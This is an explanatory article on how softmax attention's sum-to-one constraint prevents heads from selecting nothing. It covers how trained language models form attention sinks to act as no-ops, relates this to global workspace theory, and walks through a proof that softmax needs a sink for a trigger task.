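# The sum-to-one constraint in softmax attention and whether attention can select nothing

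## What softmax attention computes and what selecting nothing would mean

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. It processes text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words), in parallel, through a stack of layers. Attention is the part of each layer that carries information from one token to another. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first transformer, which was built for machine translation. Its form of attention, which most later transformers have kept, uses a function called softmax to compute what share of the incoming information each token supplies.

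The shares always add up to one. Under this sum-to-one constraint, if one share falls, the others rise to make up for it, so no setting amounts to "none of these". In global workspace theory, an influential theory of human consciousness, contents also compete for a limited resource. But in the theory's neural version, a content has to clear a threshold to enter the workspace, so a competition can end with nothing admitted. Whether a transformer can do anything similar depends a good deal on what "selecting nothing" means.

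### Queries, keys, values and heads

At every token position, a transformer keeps a running vector called the residual stream. It starts as a learned vector for the token, and each layer adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Layers read from it and write to it, and what one layer writes stays there unless a later layer removes it.

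An attention layer consists of several parallel heads. The first transformer had eight heads per attention layer, each working with vectors of 64 numbers, while the residual stream had 512 numbers per position. A head multiplies the residual stream at each position by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value vector. The query represents what information the position could use from elsewhere. The key represents what information the position can provide, and is matched against queries. The value is what the position contributes when its key matches a query.

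Take the sentence "Anna closed the book because she was tired". A head that helps with pronouns might produce, at "she", a query that lines up with the keys of names. "Anna" then matches well and "book" badly, and the value from "Anna" brings information about her to the position of "she". (Real heads are seldom this tidy.)

The score measures how well a query matches a key. The head computes it by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry, adding up the products, and dividing by the square root of the number of entries in each vector. Vaswani and colleagues included the division because these sums tend to grow with the number of entries, and they suspected that very large scores push softmax into a region where the training signal almost vanishes. Scores can be positive or negative, and the formula sets no fixed scale for them, so a score of 3, for example, doesn't by itself indicate a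 good match.

### From scores to weights

Softmax turns the scores of one query into attention weights. If there are *n* items with scores $s_1$ to $s_n$, the weight on item *j* is

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} + \dots + e^{s_n}}$$

where *e* is about 2.718. The exponential makes every number positive, and the division makes the results add up to one. Here are three items under two sets of scores:

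| Item | Score | Exponential | Weight | Lower score | Exponential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | −8 | 0.0003355 | 0.67 |
| B | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | −9 | 0.0001234 | 0.24 |
| C | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | −10 | 0.0000454 | 0.09 |
| Total | | 11.11 | 1.00 | | 0.0005043 | 1.00 |

With the lower scores, every item is a far worse match and the exponentials are about 22,000 times smaller, but the weights are identical. Adding a constant *c* to every score multiplies every exponential by $e^c$, which cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) lists this invariance among the desirable properties of softmax, and for many purposes it is one. In attention, it means that the weights depend only on the differences between scores. If those differences are the same, the weights are the same whether A is the best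 of three good matches or the least bad of three poor ones.

Lee (2026), in *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention*, makes the same point by splitting each score into the average score for that query and the item's distance above or below that average. Subtracting the average from every score leaves the softmax weights unchanged. The remaining distances sum to zero by construction, which is why Lee describes attention as a zero-sum competition among the visible positions. The average is an imperfect measure of relevance because, as Lee points out, a query vector with large entries produces high scores with all keys, relevant or not. Still, any sign in the scores that the whole context is a poor match would be in this average, which softmax removes.

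An item's weight is therefore a poor measure of how well that item matches the query. If a fourth item is added with a score of 2, the same as item A's, the weight on A drops from 0.67 to 0.40, although neither A nor the query has changed. In *Screening Is Enough*, Nakanishi (2026) calls for an absolute measure of relevance, which among other things does not depend on the other keys and can be zero for all keys at once. Softmax cannot reject every key because its weights must sum to one.

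The sum-to-one constraint has its most extreme effect on the first token in language models that write from left to right. Each position in these models can attend only to itself and to earlier positions, so the first token can attend only to itself. Its weight on itself is exactly one, as Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) note in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*. The weight is the same whether the score is 50 or −50.

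Softmax cannot fully reject a single key either, because an exponential is never zero and so every visible key gets some weight, however small. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a weight reaches zero only if the gap between its score and some other score becomes infinite. Designers use this to hide later tokens from earlier ones, by setting the hidden tokens' scores to minus infinity. But the rule for what to hide is fixed in advance and doesn't depend on whether any key matches the query. The same method couldn't reject every key, because with every score at minus infinity the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

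### Why the output is an average

Once the head has its weights, it multiplies each value by the weight on its item and adds up the results:

$$o = a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + \dots + a_n v_n$$

Another learned matrix then converts this sum into the format of the residual stream. This step doesn't affect what follows, because applying the matrix to each value before summing gives the same result.

Because the weights are positive and sum to one, the output is a weighted average of the values. Suppose each value is a single number, with 10 for item A, 4 for B and 2 for C. The weights in the table then give an output of about 7.8. Any other softmax weights would also give an output between 2 and 10, because an average cannot fall outside the range of its inputs, so the output cannot be zero. Similarly, when the values are vectors, the output must lie within the region they enclose.

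That leaves two ways for a head to add nothing. One is for the values to cancel, as +3 and −3 do under equal weights. This is fragile because the weights change with every query, and the values would have to cancel under each new set.

The other way is for nearly all the weight to fall on an item whose value is close to zero. If we add a fourth item to the example, with a score fixed at 0 and a value of 0, it takes about 8% of the weight when the other scores are 2, 1 and 0, and the output falls from 7.8 to 7.2. When the other scores are −8, −9 and −10, it takes 99.95% of the weight and the output falls to about 0.004. In this second case the head performs a no-op, meaning it adds almost nothing to the residual stream. The fixed score gives the other scores a reference point, so the head can now respond differently to good and bad matches.

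A head can still perform a no-op under the sum-to-one constraint, but it must put its weight on some item. Su and colleagues, who survey more than 200 studies, describe standard attention as lacking a natural "null" option. Trained models learn to use certain positions, which researchers call attention sinks, as a substitute.

### Equal weights are not an abstention

A head cannot select nothing by spreading its weight evenly, because its output is then the plain average of all the values. With a thousand items, each gets a weight of only 0.001, but the weights still add up to one. In the three-item example, the average is 5.3, not much below the 7.8 that the head produced when it gave item A the most weight.

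As the query vector shrinks towards zero, all the scores shrink towards zero with it and each weight approaches one third. Attention then blends the three tokens equally instead of selecting nothing. Scaling the query up concentrates the weight on the token with the highest score.

A partial exception occurs when the values point in unrelated directions, because they largely cancel in an equally weighted average. The length of the result shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of items, so a hundred such values would average to a vector about a tenth as long as a typical one. However, any component the values share survives at full strength, so a head could rely on this cancellation only if its context were suitably random. Equal weights can also result from equally good matches or equally bad ones, so the weights alone don't show which occurred.

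### Three meanings of selecting nothing

The phrase "selecting nothing" can refer to at least three different things.

- **Zero weight.** Every item gets a weight of zero. Softmax rules this out by arithmetic.
- **Zero output.** A head adds nothing to the residual stream, whatever its weights are. Softmax makes this awkward but allows it.
- **An empty workspace.** No content gets into a store that the whole system shares. This is a fact about the system, and one cannot read it off the weights of any single head.

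If a head gives every item zero weight, its output is zero. But a head can also output zero by putting all its weight on an item whose value is zero. In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, when one head outputs zero, the other 1,023 can still add to the residual stream. Even if every head output zero, the residual stream would still hold the token's embedding and whatever the feed-forward layers (the other component of each layer, which works on one position at a time) had added.

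Only the empty workspace corresponds to anything in the theory of consciousness.

### Global workspace theory

The psychologist Bernard Baars set out the idea in 1988. The brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, such as recognising faces, parsing sentences and keeping one's balance, mostly without awareness. These processes have no way to share results on their own, so the theory adds a global workspace, a store of small capacity that all of them can read. Contents compete to get in, and the workspace broadcasts whatever wins, so that a person can talk about it, remember it or plan around it. A content's entry into the workspace is called its access. Dehaene and Naccache, two of the theory's main proponents, hold in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that access is all there is to being conscious of something. Others dispute this, but the functional part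 of the theory does not depend on this claim. Huang and Wang (2026), for instance, use it in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* to study models that handle both images and text, without claiming that the models have experiences.

Dehaene, Naccache and the neuroscientist Jean-Pierre Changeux turned this into a theory about neurons. In their version, the workspace is a network of cells with long-range connections, especially dense in the prefrontal and parietal parts of the brain, and a content must meet a minimum standard to enter it. Gaillard, Dehaene and colleagues (2009), in *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access*, state three conditions for something a person sees. Neurons in the visual areas must represent it explicitly, that activity must be strong enough and last long enough to reach a second stage of processing, and it must then set off ignition, which is sudden, self-sustaining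 activity across much of the brain. A stimulus that doesn't meet these conditions causes some local activity, which quickly dies away.

The second condition is the one with no counterpart in softmax. It sets a bar in terms of the content's own strength and duration, where a softmax weight reflects only how an item compares with the others on the list. A faint stimulus can therefore fail to gain access even if it has no rival at all, whereas a lone item under softmax gets a weight of one. (That the stimulus fails does not make the workspace empty, of course. Some other thought may already be occupying it.)

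### Why the difference matters for transformers

Attention is the obvious place to look for a workspace competition in a transformer, because many items share a limited total and a few can take most of it. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on how to assess AI systems for consciousness, discusses the concern that transformers have no real competition over a bottleneck of limited capacity. It finds a partial answer in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). In that paper, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found that the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a small set of internal representations that it can report on and reason with, while most of its processing happens outside them.

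If something like a workspace exists in these models, it is a pattern in the residual stream to which many heads and feed-forward layers contribute, not something inside a single head. The fact that softmax weights always sum to one therefore doesn't show that a transformer's workspace must always contain something. A head can give 99.95% of its weight to an item with an empty value. It can also move plenty of information that never reaches the workspace. Dehaene and Naccache cite the running count of characters that language models keep to predict where a line of text will end. Models use this count regularly, but it stays out of the reportable set unless a task calls for it.

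Conversely, changing attention so that every head can output exactly zero would give each head a null option, but that change alone would not create a threshold for the system as a whole.

Whether entry in these models has a threshold is therefore a separate empirical question that remains open. Gurnee and colleagues saw some competition for access but could not tell whether it resembles ignition. Dehaene and Naccache note that when the model receives ambiguous evidence, the early layers represent the ambiguity and the later ones settle abruptly on one reading. This is suggestive, but it concerns which of two competing readings enters the workspace. Softmax also gives nearly all the weight to one option when its score is far enough ahead, and it cannot give every option zero weight. Dehaene and Naccache propose a more telling test, which is to show a model that accepts images the same picture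 at different levels of contrast and check whether the workspace representations stay off until some threshold while the response of earlier layers varies with the contrast.

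## Attention sinks in trained language models

The designers of the first transformers did not give attention heads an item with an empty value to fall back on, but training produced one anyway. Researchers noticed it in 2019 in BERT, a model that reads whole passages at once, and named it an "attention sink" in 2023, when it helped explain why language models break down on very long texts.

### Separator tokens in BERT

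BERT is an early language model trained to fill in hidden words in text. Each of its positions can attend to tokens on both sides, and a special separator token marks the end of each stretch of text. In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through BERT and recorded the attention weights of all 144 heads. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of the attention went to separators. Most passages had 128 tokens, two of them separators, so an even spread would have given the separators about 1/64 of the attention.

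Clark and colleagues suspected that a head attends to the separator as a no-op when its usual function doesn't apply. For example, one head in layer 8 connects direct objects to their verbs. It finds the right verb 87% of the time, against 40% for the best rule based on distance alone. Words other than nouns are seldom direct objects, and from most of those words the head attends to the separator. Another possible explanation is that the separators collect a summary of the passage, which other heads then read. If so, heads should attend broadly over the passage when they update a separator's own vector, but more than 90% of the weight at those positions goes to the separators themselves.

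Clark and colleagues also calculated how much a small change in each attention weight would affect BERT's errors on the hidden words. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to separators becomes high, small changes to those weights would hardly affect the errors. This fits the no-op reading, but the calculation covers only small changes, and they offered the reading as speculation.

### The first tokens of a text

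Models that write from left to right store the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them for each new token, and this store grows as a conversation gets longer. An obvious way to limit its size is a sliding window, which keeps only the last thousand tokens or so. MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable* reports that when Guangxuan Xiao tried this as an intern at Meta in the summer of 2023, the models produced nonsense as soon as the first few tokens of the text dropped out of memory.

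Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, measured the collapse in terms of perplexity. A perplexity of 5 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it had five equally likely ones to choose from. They tested Meta's Llama 2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens:

| Tokens in memory | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| The last 1,024 | 5,158 |
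| The first 4 and the last 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks in place of the first 4, and the last 1,020 | 5.60 |

The first four tokens of a book can hardly matter to the wording tens of thousands of tokens later, and replacing them with line breaks worked almost as well as keeping them. So the model depended on having some token in those positions, but the token's meaning mattered little. The effect of removing the first tokens varied widely between models. Perplexity rose from 15 to 460 for MPT-7B, but only from 12 to 18 for Falcon-7B.

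In Llama 2-7B, heads above the bottom two layers put much of their weight on the first token. Xiao called such positions attention sinks, after the graph theory term for a node with arrows leading in but none leading out. Xiao and colleagues attribute them to the sum-to-one constraint. When nothing in the context matches a query well, a head must still assign all its weight, and the first tokens are convenient because every later token can attend to them. If the first tokens are removed from memory, their weight passes to the remaining tokens, and heads that had added almost nothing now add a blend of recent tokens. Permanently keeping the first four tokens, alongside the sliding window of recent ones, let models run stably on texts of four million tokens.

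Why four tokens and not one? Xiao and colleagues suspected that the training texts were to blame, because they began at arbitrary points and so had no consistent first token. To test this they trained three small models of 160 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). One was standard. In another, every training text began with the same extra token, whose vector the model could learn. The third had what they call a zero sink, which adds 1 to the softmax denominator. This has the same effect as an extra item whose key and value are both zero. The perplexities, again with 1,024 tokens in memory, were as follows:

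| Model | No initial tokens kept | 1 kept | 2 kept | 4 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 27.87 | 18.49 | 18.05 | 18.05 |
| Learned sink token | 1,235 | 18.01 | 18.01 | 18.02 |
| Zero sink | 29,214 | 19.90 | 18.27 | 18.01 |

The model with the learned token needed only one sink and did about as well as the standard model on seven benchmarks. But it depended far more on its sink. When the learned token dropped out of memory, the model's perplexity rose to 1,235, while the standard model's reached only 28 without its first tokens.

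The zero sink worked less well, although it provides the empty item that a head seems to need. The model still used its first tokens as sinks. A likely reason is that the zero sink's score is always 0, so it can take nearly all the weight from a thousand real tokens only if their scores average well below −7. Learning to score so many tokens that low may be harder than learning a high score for one.

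### How a sink produces a no-op

Gu and colleagues measured how this works in LLaMA3-8B, a later Meta model. The first token can attend only to itself, so its vector doesn't depend on later tokens. From about the second layer, that vector is far longer than those at other positions, because a few of its entries are enormous. Each layer rescales its input before computing queries, keys and values, and after the rescaling these entries dominate while the rest shrink. As a result, the first token's key vector points in an unusual direction.

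An attention score depends on the lengths of the query and key and the angle between them. The first token's key is shorter than average, which by itself would lower its scores, but its angle to other tokens' queries is small enough to outweigh this. The first token therefore gets a high score from most queries, and softmax gives it most of the weight. Its value is also much shorter than average, so the weighted value is still very short and the head hardly changes the residual stream.

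Suppose the first token gets a score of 8 and twenty other tokens get 0. The exponentials are 2,981 for the first token and 1 for each of the others, so the first token gets 99.3% of the weight. If its value vector is a twentieth as long as each of the others, the output is at most about 6% as long as an ordinary value vector. Now suppose one of the twenty matches the query and scores 12. Its exponential is about 163,000, so it gets 98% of the weight and the head outputs nearly all of its value. If no token matches and we delete the first token, as the sliding window does, each of the twenty goes from 0.03% of the weight to 5%, and the head outputs the plain average of their values.

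In the example, a match has to score above 8 to get more weight than the sink. A real sink can set a consistent threshold like this only if different queries give it roughly the same score. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, found that they do in the language model OLMo-7B. They added 128 different tokens, one at a time, to the end of a short text and compared the scores in layer 24. The scores on the sink varied much less than the scores on ordinary tokens. However, many tokens with low scores can together take most of the weight from the sink. With 20,000 tokens at a score of 0, the sink in the example would keep only 13% of the weight. Gu and colleagues did find that sinks tend to weaken as texts get longer.

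They also tested directly whether the small value matters. In a small model, they gave every head an extra learned key with a value fixed at zero. About 73% of heads then had their sink on the extra key and none had it on the first token, with no loss in prediction quality. Then they replaced the zero with a fixed vector. When the vector's norm was large enough, only 1.5% of heads still used the extra key as a sink, and 26% had their sink on the first token again. So a sink needs a value that adds little to the head's output, as well as a suitable key.

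In ordinary models, the sink's output isn't exactly zero. A survey by Su and colleagues describes research according to which a sink acts as a bias, because it adds nearly the same vector at every position, whatever the text. A constant vector carries no information about the context, and later layers could learn to compensate for it, so attending to the sink is a no-op for most purposes.

Other work in the survey traces the enormous entries to a few very large weights in the early feed-forward layers. An experiment on Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B provides some causal evidence for this. The model divides its feed-forward layers into 6,144 small networks, only a few of which process each token. When researchers removed three particular networks, the sinks collapsed and the model's output became repetitive. The model therefore depends heavily on those networks, but the loss of the sinks may not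 have caused all of the damage.

### How common sinks are and when they form

Gu and colleagues also devised a metric for counting sinks. For each head, they average the weight that all positions in a text give to the first token. If the average is above 0.3, the head counts as having a sink. The metric is the share of heads that pass:

$$\text{sink metric} = \frac{\text{number of heads with } \frac{1}{T}\left(a_{1,1} + a_{2,1} + \dots + a_{T,1}\right) > 0.3}{\text{number of heads}}$$

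Here *T* is the number of tokens in the text and $a_{i,1}$ is the weight that position *i* gives to the first token. On texts of 64 tokens, the result was 99% for LLaMA3-8B and 77% for GPT2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019. Further training to turn LLaMA3-8B into a chatbot made almost no difference. The model still scored 91% on random tokens, so the text does not need to make sense. When the text was a single repeated token, the metric fell to zero because every position, including the first, had the same vector.

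These percentages depend on the threshold. A head that just passes at 0.3 may put 70% of its weight on other tokens. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, used a threshold of 0.8 on a closely related model, Llama 3.1-8B, and found that 46% of heads passed. Neither this figure nor the earlier percentages measure the share of heads that do nothing.

Sinks emerge during training. Gu and colleagues trained small models for 20,000 steps and saw sinks appear between about step 1,000 and step 2,000 and then become stronger. A lower learning rate (the size of the adjustments that training makes at each step) delayed them, and they did not form when there was too little training text. Only about 18% of heads in the standard version of these models ended up with a sink, so not every trained transformer has the near-universal sinks of LLaMA3-8B.

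Guo and colleagues studied how sinks form in a model small enough to analyse mathematically, with one attention head and one feed-forward layer. The model learned to predict the next character in a string. Most characters were followed by one chosen according to letter-pair frequencies from Shakespeare. The exceptions were the triggers "t", "e" and the space, which were followed by a copy of the character before them, so "ht" was followed by another "h". The feed-forward layer learned the letter-pair frequencies, and the head learned to copy. At a trigger, the head attended to the preceding character. At every other character, it attended to the marker at the start of the string, which had the shortest value vector.

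The model had nearly learned both tasks after 1,000 steps, but the scores on the start marker kept rising and its value kept shrinking long afterwards. Guo and colleagues explain this as mutual reinforcement. While the marker's value is small, extra weight on it does no harm and keeps unwanted values out of the output, so training raises its score. Once the marker has most of the weight, whatever remains in its value affects nearly every prediction, so training shrinks that value further. They saw a similar pattern in layer 24 of OLMo-7B, where the combined weight on the first token and on full stops quickly rose above 90%, and their values shrank between about step 10,000 and step 100,000. Su and colleagues still list the training dynamics of sinks as an open problem. For instance, it's unclear how the large weights, the enormous entries and the sinks come to line up with each other.

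### Heads that switch

If sinks are no-ops, a single head should add substantially to the residual stream on some inputs and almost nothing on others. Guo and colleagues call the head active in the first case and dormant in the second, and they found such a head in layer 16 of Llama 2-7B. It attends to various tokens in code from GitHub, but to the first token in Wikipedia articles. When they set the head's output to zero, prediction error rose significantly on code and hardly changed on Wikipedia. This is stronger evidence than an attention map, because it shows that the model could do without the head on the same text where the head had a sink.

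Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B as following an if-else rule. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise, it attends to the marker at the start of the text. In their example, the apostrophe had the longest value vector and the start marker had the shortest, so the head makes a large update for the apostrophe and a very small one for the start marker.

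These two cases are clearer than most. Guo and colleagues chose the Llama head because its condition is easy to interpret, and they note that other heads depend on context in less obvious ways.

### Do sinks exist to limit mixing?

Large models have sinks in most of their heads. Barbero and colleagues propose that these sinks are useful because they let heads do nothing, which prevents over-mixing. Attention makes each position's vector a little more like those of the positions it attends to. If this happens in every head of every layer, the vectors become so similar that the differences between tokens disappear. The risk should grow with the number of layers and the length of the text.

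Their mathematical argument puts an upper limit on how much a change in one token can affect the final vector of another. The change can travel along many paths through the layers, and each path contributes in proportion to the product of the attention weights along it. A path with a weight of 0.1 at each of three layers contributes 0.001. If sinks reduce those weights to 0.01, it contributes a millionth. (The calculation leaves out the effect of the change on the attention weights themselves.)

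Barbero and colleagues tested this on Gemma 7B by changing one word in a text, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracking how far the vectors at other positions moved. Without the start marker, the change spread much further. But removing the marker may do more than increase mixing. They also trained small models that always had the marker in first place, and removing it from those models eliminated the sinks and raised perplexity from about 15 to about 1,900. If Gemma depends on its marker in the same way, the Gemma test compared a working model with a broken one.

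Their training runs are more convincing. They trained models of 120 million parameters on texts of different lengths, keeping the total amount of text the same. The models trained on 128-token texts had essentially no sinks, while those trained on longer texts had many, although they all predicted text about equally well. The no-op account alone doesn't obviously explain this, because a head that attends to direct objects has none to attend to at most words, even in a short text.

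The effect of model size is less clear. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads above the 0.8 threshold rises from 46% at 8 billion parameters to 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. Gu and colleagues compared five families and found a trend with size in only one, but at their lower threshold the share is already close to 100% in many models.

The two accounts are mostly complementary. The no-op account describes what a head does at a given token, and the over-mixing account suggests why this helps the network as a whole. Barbero and colleagues call the apostrophe head's default an approximate no-op. Guo and colleagues nearly combine the accounts when they say that a head becomes dormant if the model can predict the next token without it and adding the value of any ordinary token would make the prediction worse.

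Still, over-mixing can't be the whole explanation. The character model has a sink with only one attention layer, so there is no repeated mixing to prevent. Sinks also aren't the only way to limit mixing, since Gu and colleagues found almost none in models whose attention weights don't have to sum to one.

### How many heads are inactive

A sink is easy to see in an attention map, but it may not mean that the head is inactive. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this by switching off heads in 14 models from three families. They tried 12 ways of identifying inactive heads, including the average weight on the first token, the length of the values and the length of the head's output. They set the outputs of the selected heads to zero while each model answered MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects.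 The selected heads could differ from question to question.

When they selected heads by first-token weight, they could remove 4.6% of heads on average before accuracy dropped by more than 1%. When they used the best of the other measures for each model, they could remove 12.2%. Choosing the best of eleven measures after seeing the results inflates that figure somewhat, but one measure ranked first for 8 of the 14 models and in the top three for 13. That measure compares the average length of a head's output with that of other heads in the same layer.

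For Llama 3.1-8B, the figures were 8.6% and 17.1%. Both are far below the 46% of heads that Barbero and colleagues found putting more than 0.8 of their weight on the first token. The prompts differed, and many small contributions can together matter to the model's output. Averaging over a text also hides the tokens where a head is active. The apostrophe head would look inactive in any text with few apostrophes, but removing it could still damage the model's output at each one.

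A head without an obvious sink can still output almost nothing by dividing its weight among several tokens with short value vectors. Sinks can also hold useful information. MIT HAN Lab notes that, in models that process images, researchers have found that background patches with high attention can serve as scratchpads for computation.

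## A proof that softmax needs a sink for some tasks

Most large language models have attention sinks, but that doesn't show that they need them, because training might favour sinks over other solutions that would work equally well. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that, for at least one task, a single softmax attention layer can be accurate only if it puts almost all its weight on one fixed token whenever it should output nothing. This holds whatever the training method.

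### The trigger task

The task simplifies what Gemma's apostrophe head does, which is to respond to one kind of token and otherwise add almost nothing. Every sequence begins with a start marker. One later token, at a random position, is the trigger, and the rest are ordinary. At the trigger, the model must output the mean of the tokens so far, including the trigger but not the start marker. At every other position it must output zero.

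Each token is a list of numbers. The first three are flags that identify it as the start marker, the trigger or an ordinary token. The rest are its content, which is random for every token except the start marker, whose content is always zero. Here is a sequence of five tokens with two content numbers each:

| Position | Token | Vector | Target output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start marker | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | zero |
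| 2 | A | (0, 0, 1, 0.6, −0.2) | zero |
| 3 | B | (0, 0, 1, 0.2, 0.8) | zero |
| 4 | Trigger | (0, 1, 0, 0.1, 0.3) | (0, 0.33, 0.67, 0.3, 0.3) |
| 5 | C | (0, 0, 1, −0.5, 0.4) | zero |

A softmax head can do this with a sink. Suppose the start marker's value is zero and every other token's value is the token itself. At ordinary tokens, the head gives the start marker a score of 10 and everything else 0. Even at position 5, the marker gets 99.98% of the weight and the output is almost zero. At the trigger, the head reverses the scores, so A, B and the trigger get almost exactly a third of the weight each. Larger scores can make the error as small as we like, but never zero.

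### The single-layer theorem

Ran-Milo measures error by the worst case, which is the largest distance between output and target at any position in any possible sequence. The first theorem concerns a single attention layer with one head. For any small numbers $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, there is an error level $\eta$ such that every softmax model with a worst-case error of at most $\eta$ satisfies

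$$\Pr\left(a_{i,1} \ge 1-\varepsilon \ \text{ at every ordinary position } i\right) \ge 1-\delta$$

Here $a_{i,1}$ is the weight that position *i* gives to the start marker, and the probability is over random sequences. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.001$, for example, a sufficiently accurate model gives the marker at least 99% of the weight at every ordinary position, in at least 99.9% of sequences. The required accuracy depends on sequence length, vector size and the distribution of the content.

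### Why no other solution works

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a model is extremely accurate, but at some ordinary position it regularly leaves 10% of its attention weight on ordinary tokens.

The marker can attend only to itself, so its output is its own value vector. Because the target there is zero, this vector can have length at most $\eta$.

In the shortest case, the marker is followed by one ordinary token, A. The output at A has only two parts, one from the marker and one from A itself, and their sum must be within $\eta$ of zero. The marker's part is at most $\eta$ long, so A's part is at most $2\eta$ long. If another ordinary token, B, follows A, then A's contribution to the output at B is at most $4\eta$ long, because the error and the marker's part are each at most $\eta$ and B's own part is at most $2\eta$.

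These limits also hold in longer sequences, because adding an item under softmax can only lower the weights of the existing items. A token that gets a substantial weight must therefore have a tiny value. With an error of 0.001 and a weight of 0.1, A's value could have a length of at most 0.04, although A itself has a length of about 1.2. As the error approaches zero, the length of A's value must also approach zero.

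But the model also needs that value. If the trigger comes right after A, for example, the target is the average of A and the trigger. A's value is the same whichever token attends to it, so the trigger also receives the shrunken value, and even full attention weight on A can't restore what was lost.

The size of the trigger's own contribution could still carry some information about A, because the weights at the trigger depend on A's score. But this contribution always points in the direction of the trigger's value, so it can vary with A along only one line. The theorem therefore requires at least two content numbers.

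To close the loophole, Ran-Milo compares two crushed tokens that differ in only one content number. Such a pair must exist because the content varies continuously and the model crushes more than a negligible share of possible tokens. Suppose the pair is A and a copy of A whose first content number is −0.4 instead of 0.6. If the same trigger follows each, the target's first content number is 0.35 for A and −0.15 for the copy. The model's outputs, however, can differ noticeably only along the direction of the trigger's value. Ran-Milo chooses a content number that doesn't lie mainly along that direction. This leaves a gap between outputs and targets that stays the same size however small $\eta$ is, so the model can't be extremely accurate.

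Tokens after the trigger need a further step, because they could leak weight to the trigger. When the trigger comes straight after the marker, the correct output is the trigger itself, so its value can't be tiny. Later tokens can therefore give it only a little weight, at most about 4% if the error is 0.01. If they leak more than that, the rest must go to ordinary tokens. Moving the trigger to the end of the sequence can only raise the weights that ordinary tokens give one another, because the trigger no longer takes any of their weight. The leak to ordinary tokens therefore remains, and the first part of the proof rules it out.

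The proof deals with both of the ways to add nothing that the first section described. Cancellation fails because the values would have to cancel in every sequence, including those with only one ordinary token. That leaves an item with an empty value, and the marker is the only token whose value the model can afford to lose. (Without the marker, a softmax layer couldn't do the task at all. The first token would be an ordinary one that has to output its own value, so the values of all ordinary tokens would have to be close to zero.)

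Training also seems to produce a sink. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) trained a head to output zero for some tokens and reproduce the others. In the runs they tested, the head learned to use a sink rather than values that cancel.

### With several layers, the guarantee is weaker

Ran-Milo's second theorem covers stacks of any depth, with one head per layer and no residual stream or feed-forward layers. If the stack is accurate enough and the trigger is at position 3 or later, with high probability at least one layer has an ordinary position that gives nearly all its attention weight to the marker. The theorem doesn't identify the layer.

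In such a stack, the final output at each position is still a weighted average of the original tokens, multiplied by the value matrices of all the layers in turn. At position 2, the combined weight on the token itself is the product of its weights on itself in each layer. If that weight is at least 10% in each of four layers, the product is at least 0.0001. This bound is small, but it stays fixed as the error approaches zero, so the token's combined value must again approach zero, and the model can't output the mean at the trigger.

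The argument uses only position 2, where a token can attend only to the marker and itself, so it guarantees only that the second token gives nearly all its weight to the marker in some layer. For deeper networks, the theorem doesn't establish a sink in the usual sense of a token that receives weight from many queries.

### ReLU attention needs no sink

The third theorem shows that the task itself doesn't require a sink. ReLU attention replaces softmax with a simpler rule, which turns negative scores into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Ran-Milo also divides by the number of tokens so far, leaving out the marker:

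$$a_{i,k} = \frac{\max(0,\, s_{i,k})}{i-1}$$

Here $s_{i,k}$ is the score that position *i* gives to position *k*, and the divisor is 1 at the first position. The division is there because the task is to compute a mean. If every token appeared twice, the sum would double but the mean would stay the same. The division doesn't make the weights add up to one.

The solution needs only the flags. Let the score be 1 when the query comes from the trigger and the key belongs to the trigger or an ordinary token, and 0 in every other case. At position 4 in the example, A, B and the trigger each get a weight of exactly one third and the marker gets none, so the output is the mean. At every other position, all the weights are zero and so is the output. The error is exactly zero, which softmax can only approach. (Language models with ReLU weights raise further issues, which a later section covers.)

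### What trained models do

The theorems describe what an accurate model must look like. Ran-Milo also trained models on the task to see what they learn. Each sequence had 16 tokens, and each token had 13 content numbers between −1 and 1. Training continued until the largest error in a batch of 128 sequences was below 0.01.

Ran-Milo tested the single-layer models on 1,000 sequences with the trigger at position 8. The softmax model gave the start marker close to 100% of the weight at every ordinary position, with almost no variation between sequences. A ReLU model with otherwise identical settings was about as accurate but gave the marker close to zero weight.

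The larger models had several heads per layer and a residual stream, neither of which the second theorem covers. In a softmax model with two layers of two heads, all four heads had strong sinks. In a softmax model with four layers of four heads, every layer had at least one head with a sink, but the third head in the last layer gave the marker almost no weight at any later position. No head in the ReLU models of the same sizes formed a sink. For these larger models, Ran-Milo shows attention maps for single test sequences, so this evidence is more illustrative than quantitative.

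The head without a sink is compatible with the theorem, which requires a sink only somewhere in the network. But the head's attention map doesn't show whether the head was doing anything. If its value vectors were close to zero for all tokens, it would add almost nothing wherever it attended. In a model with a residual stream, another head could also cancel its output.

### Which changes to attention the proof covers

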